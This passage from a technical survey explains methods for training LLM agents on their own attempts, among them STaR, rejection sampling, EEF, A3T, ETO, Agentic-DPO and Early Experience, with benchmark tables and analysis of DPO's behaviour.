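One worked example is a question about where you put your grapes just before checking out, with five options. In step 3, the option "grocery cart" is labeled "CORRECT", and the reasoning is that the answer should be a place that holds groceries before checkout. The training example has the same kind of reasoning but omits the label, as if the model had found the answer without help.

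Without step 3, the loop eventually stalls. Questions the model fails add nothing to the next round of training, so once the model stops solving new questions, the data stop changing. Zelikman and colleagues tested the loop with and without step 3 on GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model, using multiple-choice questions about everyday knowledge (CommonsenseQA) and school mathematics problems (GSM8K). The table gives the accuracy and the share of training questions that ended up in the data.

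| | CommonsenseQA accuracy (%) | Questions used (%) | GSM8K accuracy (%) | Questions used (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worked examples only, no training | 36.6 | about 0 | 3.1 | about 0 |
| Fine-tuned on answers without reasoning | 60.0 | 100 | 5.8 | 100 |
| STaR without the second try | 68.8 | 69.7 | 10.1 | 25.0 |
| STaR | 72.5 | 86.7 | 10.7 | 28.7 |

STaR did better than training on the answers alone and used fewer questions. On CommonsenseQA it nearly matched a fine-tuned GPT-3, which was about 30 times larger and scored 73.0. The second try helped much less in mathematics, where it supplied 0.5 percent of the GSM8K questions, compared with 8.5 percent of the CommonsenseQA questions. More than 70 percent of the mathematics problems never entered the data.

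Steps 2 and 3 check only the answer, so with five options a guess passes one time in five, and the reasoning before it becomes a training target. Some of the accepted reasoning stated that the chosen option had the property in the question without explaining why. Raising the sampling temperature, which makes the model's word choices more random, produced more correct answers reached by faulty reasoning. At higher temperatures, the written working on addition problems became meaningless and the model stopped improving.

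An agent's trajectory has many more places where a mistake can go unnoticed because the final result is good. Software agents can even repeat the same action for a while and still pass the tests. *Step Rejection Fine-Tuning* uses a critic model to mark whether each step is worth training on. On SWE-bench Verified, this did better than accepting or rejecting whole trajectories.

### An agent version that did worse than cloning

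Zhang and colleagues tried STaR's rule on agents in their work on early experience. At each step of the expert trajectories, Llama-3.1-8B wrote a rationale for the expert's action. They kept the step only if the model's predicted action matched the expert's, and then fine-tuned the model to write the rationale followed by the action. They tried several prompts for the rationales and used the one that worked best.

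The resulting agent did worse than behaviour cloning. Its success rate was 25.0 percent in WebShop, compared with 47.3 percent for cloning, and 74.2 percent in ALFWorld, compared with 80.5 percent for cloning.

Zhang and colleagues give two reasons for the damage. First, the model's action seldom matched the expert's, so little data remained. The untrained Llama-3.1-8B completed none of the WebShop tasks and 25.0 percent of the ALFWorld tasks, and the damage was greater on WebShop, which fits this explanation. Second, nobody had tested the rationales in the environment, and they often mentioned tools or facts that didn't exist. Suppose the customer wants blue headphones, the page offers "blue with ears" and "non-ears blue", and the expert picks the latter. A rationale that calls this the only blue option is false, but STaR keeps it because the action matches, so the agent learns to write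 such sentences before it acts.

The experiment doesn't show how much each problem contributed. Cloning the expert's actions on the matching steps alone, without rationales, would help show this. The same researchers' main method also trains on rationales, after carrying out the agent's alternative actions, and it beat cloning in both environments, so rationales are not harmful in themselves. The ALFWorld result is weaker evidence than the WebShop one. Both ALFWorld scores are consistent with a test of 128 tasks, in which case the gap is eight tasks and could easily be due to chance.

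Exact matching is also harsher for agents than it was for STaR, whose multiple-choice questions each have one right answer. When an agent sensibly departs from the reference, the rule here removes the expert's step from the data, whereas KnowSelf only mislabels the step.

### How filtering changes the mix of methods

Even a perfect check can leave a skewed dataset. Let $\pi(y \mid x)$ be the probability that the model makes attempt $y$ at task $x$. If we sample from the model and keep only the correct attempts, the kept attempts follow the distribution

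$$q(y \mid x) = \frac{\pi(y \mid x)\,\mathbf{1}[y \text{ is correct}]}{Z(x)}, \qquad Z(x) = \sum_{y' \text{ correct}} \pi(y' \mid x).$$

The indicator $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ is 1 for a correct attempt and 0 otherwise, and $Z(x)$ is the model's success rate on the task. For any two correct attempts $y_A$ and $y_B$, the success rate cancels:

$$\frac{q(y_A \mid x)}{q(y_B \mid x)} = \frac{\pi(y_A \mid x)}{\pi(y_B \mid x)}.$$

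Filtering therefore does not change the relative odds of the correct methods. Suppose the model solves a task with method A in 40 percent of attempts, solves it with method B in 2 percent, and fails in the rest. Among the correct attempts, 95.2 percent use A and 4.8 percent use B, so the odds are still 20 to 1. A model that fitted this distribution exactly would use B more than twice as often as before.

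But training uses only a finite number of samples from the distribution. With eight samples, the chance of getting no example of B is $0.98^8$, or about 85 percent. It would take 149 samples to have a 95 percent chance of seeing B at least once. When B is missing, the data contain only A, and fine-tuning raises the probability of A at the expense of everything else, including B. Repeating the loop then makes B even more likely to be missed. If B drops to 0.5 percent after the first round, eight new samples will miss it 96 percent of the time.

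How much this matters depends on whether the same choice comes up in many tasks. Suppose B is the habit of looking at the second page of search results, and a thousand shopping tasks all have these odds. About 150 of them will supply at least one example of B, which the model can learn from. If an unusual algorithm solves only one programming problem, the model has no other tasks to learn it from. STaR is more likely to miss rare routes than this calculation suggests, because it makes a single attempt per question at a low temperature, which strongly favours the most probable route.

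*Differential Smoothing Mitigates Sharpening and Improves LLM Reasoning* (Gai, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) proves related results for reinforcement learning. In its setting, a model samples solutions, a checker gives each correct one a reward of 1, and training raises the expected reward with a penalty for moving away from the starting model. The first result, called *selection bias*, is that the more probable of two correct solutions at the start is at least as likely to gain probability. This is because, as explained above, a solution has to be sampled before it can earn a reward.

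Their other result, *reinforcement bias*, assumes that the checker has found every correct solution. Each solution's gain is then proportional to its starting probability. This is the same rescaling that filtering performs, not a further narrowing. In the example, if the penalty is very weak, A gains 55 percentage points and B gains 2.8, and the odds remain 20 to 1. Only the selection effect changes the odds between correct solutions. The propositions don't formally cover supervised fine-tuning on filtered samples, but the argument about missing samples still applies.

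### Easy tasks and impossible tasks

Filtering also shifts the training data toward tasks the model already does well. If the model succeeds 80 percent of the time on one task and 5 percent of the time on another, sampling ten attempts at each gives an expected 8 training examples for the easy task and 0.5 for the hard one. There is a 60 percent chance that the hard task supplies none.

This has a different cause from the loss of rare methods, and both differ from the case of a task that the model always fails, which supplies no examples however long one samples. The distinction matters because the obvious remedies help with some of these problems and not with others:

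| | More independent samples | At most one example per task |
|---|---|---|
| Rare methods disappear | Helps slowly | Can make it worse, since the one example will usually show the common method |
| Easy tasks dominate | Leaves the ratio at 16 to 1 | Cuts the ratio to about 2.5 to 1 with ten samples |
| The agent always fails | No effect | No effect |

In practice, it is hard to tell an impossible task from a very hard one. If the model succeeds once in a thousand attempts, it needs about 3,000 attempts for a 95 percent chance of at least one success.

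### A shopping agent that stops turning the page

*Exploring Expert Failures Improves LLM Agent Tuning* (Lan, Bai and colleagues, 2025) reports these effects in WebShop. GPT-4, the expert, succeeded on 4,106 of 11,338 training tasks. The researchers fine-tuned Llama-3-8B on those successes, let it attempt all the tasks, added its own successes to the data, and repeated the process. The agent eventually solved about half of the tasks that GPT-4 had failed. The rest never entered the training data.

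When nothing on the first page of results fitted the request, the agent often failed by buying something from that page anyway. For example, when asked for a memory-foam loveseat, it bought the first sofa listed, which was linen, even though a suitable sofa was on the second page. It earned a reward of 0.66.

Lan and colleagues developed Exploring Expert Failures (EEF) to make use of the tasks that GPT-4 had failed. A failed demonstration may still contain good actions. For example, GPT-4 might turn to the second page and open the right product, but then choose the wrong size. EEF starts the agent at five evenly spaced points along the failed trajectory and lets it finish the task from each. If the agent succeeds from a point after the page turn, GPT-4's actions up to that point and the agent's own actions after it become training targets.

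EEF also looks for the expert's mistakes. If the agent succeeds from one point but fails from the next, the expert probably made a mistake in between. When a later trajectory succeeds from the worse position, the agent trains on that recovery, and the training loss excludes the actions that led there. The method keeps at most one solution for each starting task and each recovery, which limits the weight of easy tasks. It chooses the solution with the fewest expert actions so that the agent has less unfamiliar behaviour to learn.

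The table compares the agents on the share of test tasks they completed, the share on which they tried the "Next" button, and the share they completed with its help.

| Training | Own attempts per task in each round | Success (%) | Tried "Next" (%) | Succeeded using "Next" (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4's successes only | 0 | 46.4 | 13.2 | 4.4 |
| With the agent's own successes | 1 | 52.0 | 9.6 | 4.0 |
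| With the agent's own successes | 6 | 53.6 | 9.2 | 4.0 |
| EEF | 6 | 58.4 | 13.2 | 6.8 |
| EEF, with GPT-3.5's trajectories added | 11 | 62.0 | 13.2 | 9.2 |

Training the agent on its own successes improved its overall performance but made it less likely to use "Next" to turn the page. Making six attempts per task instead of one added only 1.6 points, while EEF added another 4.8 with the same number of attempts. The percentages fit a test of 250 tasks, so the use of "Next" fell from about 33 tasks to 23, which could partly be chance. However, the agent went back to start a new search more often, on 8.4 percent of tasks with one attempt per task, up from 4.0 percent, and on 12.0 percent with EEF.

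EEF has two requirements that plain rejection sampling doesn't. The expert must be good enough to get part of the way through a task, and the environment must allow the agent to start from the middle of the expert's trajectory. This is possible in a simulator but usually not in a live shop with real orders.

### Asking the model for different approaches

Another remedy is to change how the model samples so that it produces rare methods more often. In *Strategically Diverse Sampling for Self-Training*, Gurung, Whitammer and Lapata (2026) did this for programming problems, in which the model writes a complete program and tests check it. They selected 1,833 training problems that their model, Qwen3-4B-Instruct, had solved at most twice in 64 independent attempts.

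They compared two ways of getting varied attempts. In Verbalized Sampling, the model lists several approaches to a problem and estimates a probability for each. In their own method, GROOT, the model draws a tree of decisions, such as which algorithm to use and then which data structure, and picks several paths through it. The researchers then gave the model each approach from either method as a hidden instruction, and the model wrote a full solution as if the idea had been its own. They discarded solutions that mentioned the instruction and trained the model on the rest with the ordinary problem statement.

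With four samples per problem, GROOT solved 155 of the problems at least once. Independent sampling solved 42, or 60 at a higher temperature. (GROOT also needs one extra call to the model per problem for the planning, which these budgets leave out.)

Gurung and colleagues then tested the trained models on hard problems from two other collections, LiveCodeBench and OJBench. The table shows the average chance of solving a problem in one attempt and in at least one of 64 attempts.

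| Training data | Solved in one attempt (%) | Solved in 64 attempts (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.2 | 5.2 |
| 4 independent samples, correct ones kept | 0.2 | 5.2 |
| 64 independent samples at a higher temperature, correct ones kept | 0.3 | 7.9 |
| 4 GROOT samples, correct ones kept | 1.4 | 15.5 |
| 4 GROOT samples, incorrect ones kept | 1.1 | 12.8 |
| 4 Verbalized Sampling samples, correct ones kept | 1.8 | 17.5 |
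| 4 Verbalized Sampling samples, incorrect ones kept | 1.1 | 14.8 |

The varied methods also find more correct answers, so the rows with incorrect solutions separate the effect of variety from that of correctness. Varied solutions that all failed their tests were better training data than correct solutions from independent sampling, even when independent sampling used 16 times as many samples. Among the varied solutions, correctness still helped. Failed programs plausibly help because the model learns from them to consider a wider range of approaches, some of which work on other problems.

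The study also compared the small model's own data with data from an expert, a related model with 235 billion parameters. The researchers doubled the length limit on answers for this comparison because models trained on the expert's data wrote longer reasoning. Training on four independent samples from the expert gave 13.4 percent in 64 attempts on the two outside collections, compared with 20.1 percent for the small model's own GROOT data and 22.8 percent for its own Verbalized Sampling data. But on new problems from the same collection as the training data, all three scored between 39 and 41 percent. Gurung and colleagues suggest that the expert's solutions may be too unlike the small model's own. Varied data from the expert did help a different small model, from Nvidia's Nemotron family, a good deal.

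These problems are hard by design, and even the best model in the table solved fewer than 2 percent of them in one attempt. On the problems that the benchmarks class as most difficult, performance was about the same regardless of training. Varied sampling can bring out methods that the model rarely uses, but it can't give the model new ones.

*Don't Repeat Yourself* (Fithian, Skobelev and Han, 2026) uses a simpler prompt and does not check the solutions. The model writes five solutions to each problem, one after another, and each time it is shown the earlier ones and asked to do something different. Training then pairs each solution with the problem alone. On three programming benchmarks, the chance of solving a problem in at least one of 100 attempts rose by 10.8, 12.5 and 12.4 percentage points. Training on five independent solutions changed it by 0.7, 1.8 and −3.4 points, as expected when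 a model trains on samples from its own distribution.

### A3T: trying unfamiliar actions and explaining them afterwards

An agent can also get variety from its environment by taking actions it wouldn't have chosen. *ReAct Meets ActRe* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2024) describes A3T, an early system that does this. Its agents use the ReAct format, writing their reasoning before each action. This hinders exploration because an action picked at random comes without any reasoning to train on.

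In A3T, a second prompted model, ActRe, writes the reasoning after an action has been chosen. Suppose the agent failed the hot-mug task because it took the cold mug straight to the cabinet. On a new attempt, the system replaces that action with a randomly chosen one, in this case `go to microwave 1`. ActRe takes the history and the new action as input and generates an explanation that the mug has to be hot before it goes into the cabinet. The system puts this explanation before the action, carries out the action, and lets the agent continue. The system keeps the resulting trajectory only if the task succeeds.

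A3T writes a reason for a given action, much as the model in STaR's second try explains a known answer. Unlike STaR, A3T doesn't need to know the right action in advance, because the environment shows whether the trajectory worked. Training then raises the probability of the actions and reasons in successful trajectories and lowers the probability of those in the agent's own failed attempts at the same task.

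Yang and colleagues trained Mistral-7B on trajectories from GPT-3.5, then ran three more rounds with up to 40 composed trajectories for each ALFWorld task that the agent had failed. They used 600 training tasks, about a sixth of those available. The share of these tasks with at least one successful trajectory rose from 82 percent to 99 percent after one round of exploration and to 100 percent after the next. A3T therefore left almost no training task without a successful example, at least in ALFWorld. On 134 new tasks, the agent's success rate was 86 percent at first, then 94, 96 and 95 percent in the next three rounds.

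In WebShop, a single attempt succeeded 49 percent of the time, close to the average person's 50 percent. The more prominent figures, 100 percent for ALFWorld and 54.8 percent for WebShop, are the shares of tasks solved by at least one of the agents from the four rounds.

ALFWorld suits this kind of exploration unusually well because each step has few enough valid commands that a random choice has a fair chance of being useful. A random edit to a large program, by contrast, would almost never fix a bug. The outcome check also doesn't test ActRe's explanations, so a pointless detour in a successful trajectory enters the data with an invented reason.

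### When familiar methods are enough

A narrower range of methods is often an improvement. If a mug could be on the countertop or in the fridge, an agent loses nothing by always checking the countertop first, as long as it then checks the fridge when the mug isn't there. Whether narrowing helps depends on whether the familiar method works on the tasks the agent will meet, and on how many attempts it gets.

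Fithian and colleagues' training for variety lowered the first-try success rate on all three benchmarks, from 75.7 to 73.5 percent, from 66.5 to 64.8, and from 35.7 to 29.3. The more varied model did better when allowed two or three attempts. This trade-off is worthwhile when tests can pick out the one program that works, but not when the agent has only one attempt, as when it places an order.

Whether encouraging variety helps also depends on how many correct solutions a problem has. If there is only one, encouraging variety mostly leads to mistakes. Gai and colleagues estimated the average number of different correct solutions per problem in four kinds of puzzle and mathematics task, then added a reward for variety to reinforcement learning. In the tasks averaging 1.5 and 3.7 solutions, the reward lowered the chance of success within eight attempts by 9.0 and 6.0 percent, respectively.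 In those averaging 6.5 and 15.7, it raised that chance by 1.0 and 3.4 percent.

Even when narrowing harms performance, the harm may show only with very many attempts. In another of their experiments, ordinary reinforcement learning beat the starting model by 9.5 points with one attempt and was still slightly ahead with 2,048. The starting model overtook it only when both had 3,072 attempts or more. Few agents get that many tries at a task when people use them, but a training loop that depends on finding rare successes may need them.

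Gurung and colleagues chose the opposite case, problems on which the model's usual approach nearly always failed, and there the varied data improved even the first attempt. This suggests using a few ordinary examples for tasks the agent already does well and varied sampling for tasks it rarely completes. For tasks it still never completes, the agent needs help from an expert or from exploration in the environment.

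## ETO and Agentic-DPO: using the agent's wrong actions as negative examples

Rejection sampling throws away failed attempts, but DPO can use them for training, with an expert's demonstration of the same task as the preferred example. ETO compares the agent's whole failed trajectory with the whole demonstration, while the more recent Agentic-DPO compares single actions.

### ETO: pairing whole trajectories

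Song, Yin and colleagues (2024), in *Trial and Error*, introduced ETO (Exploration-Based Trajectory Optimization), one of the baselines in the KnowSelf experiments. It has five steps:

1. Clone the expert's trajectories.
2. Let the cloned agent attempt each training task once.
3. Compare the attempt's reward with the demonstration's. The trajectory with the higher reward becomes the preferred one and the other the rejected one. If both complete the task, discard the pair.
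4. Train on the pairs with DPO, using the agent from step 2 as the reference model.
5. Repeat from step 2 with the new agent.

The preferred trajectory is usually the expert's. However, some WebShop demonstrations are GPT-4 attempts with rewards as low as 0.7, and the agent sometimes earns a higher reward, in which case its trajectory is preferred.

Two attempts at the same task soon have different histories but share the task description, so ETO treats each entire trajectory as one long response to that description.

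The table shows average rewards, multiplied by 100, for agents based on Llama-2-7B-Chat. "New" tasks differ from the training tasks in some important way, such as boiling lead instead of water.

| Training | WebShop | ScienceWorld, familiar | ScienceWorld, new | ALFWorld, familiar | ALFWorld, new |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cloning | 63.1 | 67.4 | 53.0 | 60.0 | 67.2 |
| Cloning, with the agent's own successes added | 63.6 | 71.6 | 54.3 | 62.9 | 66.4 |
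| Cloning, then reinforcement learning (PPO) | 64.2 | 59.4 | 51.7 | 22.1 | 29.1 |
| ETO | 67.4 | 73.8 | 65.0 | 68.6 | 72.4 |

ETO did best throughout, and its largest gain over cloning was on the new science tasks. In ALFWorld's new rooms, it completed seven more of the 134 tasks than cloning did.

The method depends on the cloning stage. When Song and colleagues skipped it and paired the untrained model's better and worse WebShop attempts, the average reward fell from 17.9 to 12.5. Fine-tuning on the better attempts instead raised the reward to 48.4, and adding ETO afterward raised it to 51.2. Negative examples seem to help only an agent that can already do much of the task.

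### What one pair teaches

One of Song and colleagues' WebShop examples is a request for a hair growth treatment in the colour "3pc" for less than 40 dollars. The cloned agent failed and the ETO agent succeeded. If these two attempts were a training pair, it would look like this:

| Step | Rejected (reward 0.5) | Preferred (reward 1) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Search for "hair growth treatment 3pc" | The same search |
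| 2 | Open the first product | Open the same product |
| 3 | Buy | Select "3pcs" |
| 4 | | Buy |

The only mistake is buying at step 3. But the log-probability of a trajectory is the sum of the log-probabilities of its actions, so the gradient of the DPO loss for this pair is

$$-\beta\,\sigma(-\beta\Delta)\left[\sum_t \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t^+ \mid h_t^+) - \sum_t \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t^- \mid h_t^-)\right].$$

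Here $\Delta$ measures how far training has already shifted the odds towards the preferred trajectory. The factor in front of the brackets is the same for every step, so the loss pushes down the probabilities of the search, the choice of product and the premature purchase with equal weight.

The search does no harm, because its text is identical in both trajectories and cancels. The second step doesn't cancel, because these agents write reasoning before each action and the two attempts give different reasons for opening the same product. Training therefore makes a sensible piece of reasoning less likely, along with the correct click that follows it.

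Some of this averages out over many pairs, because sensible steps also occur in preferred trajectories, while buying without choosing an option occurs mostly in rejected ones. The problem grows with task length, since an attempt with nine good steps and one bad one adds nine misleading terms to the loss. Song and colleagues acknowledge that ETO treats the agent as if it had gone wrong from the first step.

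### Comparing single steps

A variant of ETO compares individual actions to locate the mistake. The agent receives the expert's history up to some step, chooses the next action and finishes the task. The final reward determines whether the agent's action or the expert's counts as better. With ETO's usual settings, the average reward on WebShop fell to 8.3. A learning rate ten times lower and a larger $\beta$ raised it to 62.8, slightly below cloning.

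Song and colleagues suspect the labels were inaccurate. If an agent chooses well at step 3 but ruins the task at step 6, the good choice still counts as bad.

Finishing the task several times from each step gives a better estimate but takes a lot of compute. *Solving the Granularity Mismatch* (Gao, Sun and colleagues, 2025) compared ETO with IPR, a method that does this, using Qwen2.5-7B on ALFWorld, WebShop and a database task. IPR's average score was only slightly higher, at 63.8 against 63.5 for ETO, and cloning scored 60.9. The paper's own method, which also compares short groups of actions that serve one purpose, such as fetching an apple from the fridge, scored 67.3. Removing the group comparisons lowered the score more than removing either the whole-trajectory or the single-step comparisons.

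### How Agentic-DPO works

Chen and Yuille (2026), in *Agentic-DPO*, avoid the cost of finishing the task by assuming that the expert's action is better whenever the agent's differs from it. After an initial stage of cloning, the method repeats the following steps for five rounds:

1. Take a sample of steps from the expert trajectories.
2. At each one, show the current agent the expert's history and draw four possible next actions.
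3. Discard any action that the software can't parse, or that amounts to the expert's action (the same tool with the same arguments).
4. Of the actions that remain, make the one the agent finds most probable the rejected action. If none remain, skip the step.
5. Train on these pairs, with the expert's action preferred.

The rejected actions therefore come from the version of the agent at the start of each round. The histories come from the expert, and the environment never executes the agent's actions.

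For example, suppose a customer-service agent has to look up a shopper called Yusuf Rossi by name and postcode. A call that swaps his first and last names can become a negative example, but one that only lists the expert's arguments in a different order can't, because it counts as the same call.

With $a^*$ as the expert's action, the training loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} - \lambda\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log \pi_\theta(a^* \mid h)\right], \qquad \lambda = 0.5.$$

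The second term is ordinary cloning, as in KnowSelf's second stage. In the DPO term, Chen and Yuille divide $\beta$ by the square root of the longer action's token count, so that long actions don't dominate.

They also rewrite each pair in several formats, for instance by renaming the lookup tool or changing the notation of the call. Both actions in a pair get the same format, so the agent can't learn to prefer one format over another. In other rewrites, they insert a wrong tool call and an error message into the history before the expert's action. This gives the agent some practice at recovering from mistakes, although the inserted mistakes are not its own.

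### Results of Agentic-DPO

Chen and Yuille tested Qwen3.5 models on StableToolBench (choosing and calling tools), the retail tasks of τ-bench (serving a simulated customer) and Mind2Web (operating websites from recorded pages). GRPO is a form of reinforcement learning that compares several attempts at the same task. The table gives success or accuracy in percent.

| Training | StableToolBench, 2B | τ-bench, 2B | Mind2Web, 2B | τ-bench, 9B | Mind2Web, 9B |
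|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cloning | 57.1 | 18.0 | 35.4 | 21.7 | 45.6 |
| Cloning with rewritten formats | 83.4 | 22.1 | 42.1 | 23.8 | 52.4 |
| ETO | 85.3 | 28.5 | 48.5 | 20.9 | 56.8 |
| GRPO | 85.0 | 32.1 | not run | 40.0 | not run |
| Agentic-DPO | 90.9 | 35.2 | 52.3 | 41.4 | 64.4 |

On StableToolBench, either the rewritten formats or the five later rounds of training alone give most of the improvement over plain cloning. Cloning with rewritten formats scored 83.4, and Agentic-DPO without them scored 88.0, only 2.7 points ahead of ETO. On τ-bench, the rewriting helped little and the later training helped a lot. The 9B model's large lead over ETO there is less certain because ETO's score had a standard deviation of 11.8 points between runs. Agentic-DPO was about level with GRPO on τ-bench, and each of its training steps took 1.6 times as long as a cloning step, compared with 13.6 times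 for GRPO.

Both uses of cloning were necessary. Without the initial cloning stage, the agent's output was so malformed that accuracy was zero. Without the cloning term in the later rounds, the negative examples made the 2B model worse. It scored 72.5 on StableToolBench, compared with 83.4 from cloning with rewritten formats alone.

It is less clear how much the negative examples contribute when the cloning term is present. Chen and Yuille show that, for a negative sampled at random, the cloning and contrastive terms at first push the model in the same direction, with weights of $\lambda$ and $\beta/2$. With their settings these are 0.5 and 0.004, so the contrastive term initially adds less than 1 percent to the update. It matters more once the expert's action is probable, because the cloning gradient then shrinks. Still, some of the improvement could come from five more rounds of cloning.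 The ablations don't include a run with the cloning term alone for the same number of steps, which would settle this.

### SEAgent: a judge instead of a reference

New software often has no demonstrations. *SEAgent* (Sun, Liu et al., 2025) trains an agent to operate such software through screenshots, mouse and keyboard. One model generates practice tasks. Another, the judge, uses screenshots from the whole attempt to assess whether it succeeded, which steps were redundant and where the first mistake occurred.

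Suppose the task is to draw a green rectangle with 50 percent transparency. The agent draws the rectangle, makes it green and then changes its border instead of its transparency. The first two actions become positive examples and the third becomes a negative one. Later actions get no label. If an attempt succeeds but contains redundant steps, only the actions before the first redundant one become positive examples.

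This is more precise than labeling a whole trajectory, as ETO does, and an unusual but sensible action can count as correct. But the wrong action is not paired with a preferred one. SEAgent applies GRPO to the positive actions and adds a separate penalty, with a weight of 0.2, for the wrong ones.

The penalty raised success on tasks in the code editor VS Code from 34.8 to 37.7 percent. These percentages are consistent with 23 tasks attempted three times each, so the gain would be two more successes in 69 attempts. A penalty weight of 0.3 lowered success to 31.9 percent, and 0.8 lowered it to 23.1 percent. The original agent completed 13.0 percent of these tasks, so most of SEAgent's improvement came from the positive examples.

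The method depends heavily on the judge's accuracy, as Sun and colleagues acknowledge. On a wider set of computer tasks, 26 percent of the attempts the judge marked as successful had failed, and about 10 percent of those it marked as failed had succeeded, so some attempts get negative labels despite containing no fatal mistake. These figures cover only verdicts on whole attempts, and Sun and colleagues don't report how often the judge correctly identifies the step with the fatal mistake.

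### When the rejected action was right

Agentic-DPO has no such judge, and its test for equivalence is narrow. In the earlier example of the six closed drawers, four random guesses will all match the expert only about once in 1,300 cases, so a harmless guess almost always becomes a rejected action. These pairs largely cancel out if the expert's choices vary from task to task, but if the expert always starts with the first drawer, the agent learns this habit as if the alternatives were mistakes.

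Choosing the most probable of the differing actions adds to the risk of using a good action as a negative example, because a competent agent's most probable alternative is often good. Mind2Web can't show whether this harms the agent, because it scores each step against a recorded action. The τ-bench results are better evidence that the method helps, because they count completed tasks.

*PivotRL* (2026), from Nvidia, also samples the agent's actions at expert histories, but trains on them with reinforcement learning. A simple version that rewarded only exact matches scored 57.3 on a successor to τ-bench, slightly below cloning at 58.4. The full method accepts any action that a rule or a small judge model classifies as suitable, and scored 63.8. It also trains only on steps where the agent sometimes succeeds and sometimes fails, so not all of the gain comes from the more lenient check. On SWE-bench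 Verified, it scored 32.7 percent, below cloning at 37.4.

One can also carry out the alternative action and check whether the attempt then succeeds. *Verified Critical Step Optimization for LLM Agents* (Li, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) starts from the agent's failed attempts. A stronger model proposes replacements for weak-looking actions, and the agent continues from each replacement to the end. The original action and its replacement become a training pair only if the new attempt succeeds. On 103 research questions from the GAIA benchmark, the agent trained this way scored 49.5 percent, compared with 35.9 for the cloned agent and 38.9 for ETO. Without the check on outcomes, the score was 43.6, despite six times as many pairs.

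This check shows that the replacement can work, but not that the original action was wrong. The agent's later choices involve chance, so it might also have succeeded on a second try from its original action. Li and colleagues don't describe testing this.

### When the preferred action becomes less probable

Suppose the agent at the microwave gives the right heating command a probability of 0.5 and a wrong command 0.3, and training lowers these probabilities to 0.25 and 0.03. With $\beta = 0.1$, the DPO loss falls from 0.69 to 0.62, although the agent is now half as likely to heat the mug. The combined probability of all other actions rises from 0.2 to 0.72, and the training pair contains no information about whether those actions are any good.

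Lowering the probability of the rejected action is an easy way to reduce the loss because the loss uses log-probabilities. A preferred action's probability can at most double if it starts at 0.5, but a rejected action's log-probability can fall without limit. *Rethinking DPO* (2025) points out that the loss can keep falling in this way whatever happens to the preferred response.

Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) show in *Unintentional Unalignment* that the effect can be severe. When they trained a small model on a single prompt to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to as low as 0.01, while the probability of "Yes" rose. They traced the effect to pairs of responses that have similar internal representations in the model. *Stable Preference Optimization* (2025) also finds that training on pairs of similar responses can lower the preferred response's probability.

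This is a problem for single-step pairs, which are often two tool calls that differ in one argument. It may also help explain why ETO's single-step version scored below even the untrained model, since noisy labels alone would probably not cause such a large drop.

Nothing in ETO's loss prevents the effect. Agentic-DPO relies on its cloning term to prevent it, as do KnowSelf's second stage and Gao and colleagues' method. Razin and colleagues found that such a term helps, but when they trained models to refuse unsafe requests, removing the pairs with the most similar responses worked better. In Agentic-DPO, removing such pairs could discard the near misses that the method is designed to correct. Researchers are still looking for versions of the loss that avoid the problem, as in *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* (2026).

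### When the agent outgrows its old mistakes

DPO keeps training on a pair of responses even after the agent has stopped making the mistake in it and has little left to learn from it. The factor $\sigma(-\beta\Delta)$ in the gradient shrinks as the agent learns to rank the two responses correctly, but it shrinks slowly when $\beta$ is small. After the odds of the better response over the worse one have improved 22,000-fold, the pair still has about half its original weight with ETO's usual $\beta$ of 0.1, and 96 percent with Agentic-DPO's 0.008.

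Both methods therefore collect new mistakes each round. ETO's performance on WebShop and ScienceWorld improved for two rounds and then declined, and on ALFWorld the agent was worse after the second round than after cloning. Song and colleagues attribute this to overfitting, since every round uses the same tasks and demonstrations. Li and colleagues also saw ETO fall below the cloned agent by the third round, which they attribute to ETO penalizing good steps in failed attempts.

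In Agentic-DPO, the 2B model improved over several rounds before it began to overfit, while the 9B model performed best after one. Each extra round also adds training, so the 2B result doesn't prove that the new mistakes caused the improvement.

Li and colleagues tested more directly whether the rejected actions should be the agent's own mistakes. When the preferred actions were the stronger model's successes, using the agent's failures as the rejected actions gave 49.5 percent and using the stronger model's failures gave 46.6 percent, a difference of about three questions. The source of the preferred actions mattered more, because pairing the agent's failures with its own successes gave only 42.7 percent.

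New samples also do little to reduce covariate shift in Agentic-DPO, because the histories still come from the expert. Chen and Yuille acknowledge this limit and suggest that tasks requiring much exploration beyond the demonstrations may still need interaction with the environment.

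## Early Experience: carrying out the agent's alternatives

Agentic-DPO treats any action that differs from the expert's as worse, without checking what it would have done. Early Experience, which Zhang and colleagues presented at ICML in 2026, carries out alternative actions and uses the environment's responses as training data. This requires no reward, so it can work where the outcome isn't graded. For example, a website may confirm that it has received a form without showing whether each field was right.

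The method has two versions. In *implicit world modelling*, the agent learns to predict an action's result. In *self-reflection*, it learns to explain why the expert's action was better than the alternatives, and then to take that action.

### Collecting the outcomes

The raw material is a set of expert demonstrations, in which step $i$ has a history $h_i$ and an expert action $a_i$. The procedure at each step is as follows:

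1. Show $h_i$ to the untrained agent and sample $K$ actions $a_i^1, \dots, a_i^K$ that differ from $a_i$.
2. Carry out each of them from that point in the task, and record the observation $o_i^j$ that follows action $a_i^j$.
3. Move on to the next step of the demonstration.

Suppose the agent is at the microwave with the cold mug, and the expert's next action is to heat the mug. One alternative is `open microwave 1`, which returns a description of the inside of the microwave. Another is `go to cabinet 1`, which takes the agent to a closed cabinet. A badly formed command returns only "Nothing happens." Each alternative gives a record of the history, the action and the result, with no label for whether the action was good.

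In practice, many of the alternatives did not come from the agent. The table shows how Zhang and colleagues chose them for implicit world modelling.

| Environment | Expert steps | Alternatives at each step |
|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld | 21,031 | 8 random valid actions |
| ScienceWorld | 14,506 | 3 random valid actions |
| TravelPlanner | 1,395 | every valid action |
| WebShop | 15,464 | the agent's proposals and up to 5 random valid actions |
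| BFCLv3 | 1,264 | 10 of the agent's proposals |
| τ-bench | 5,239 | 5 of the agent's proposals |
| SearchQA | 7,691 | 30 of the agent's proposals |
| WebArena | 7,044 | 5 of the agent's proposals |

For self-reflection in ALFWorld and ScienceWorld, the agent itself proposed the alternative actions, and a random valid action replaced any proposal the simulator wouldn't accept.

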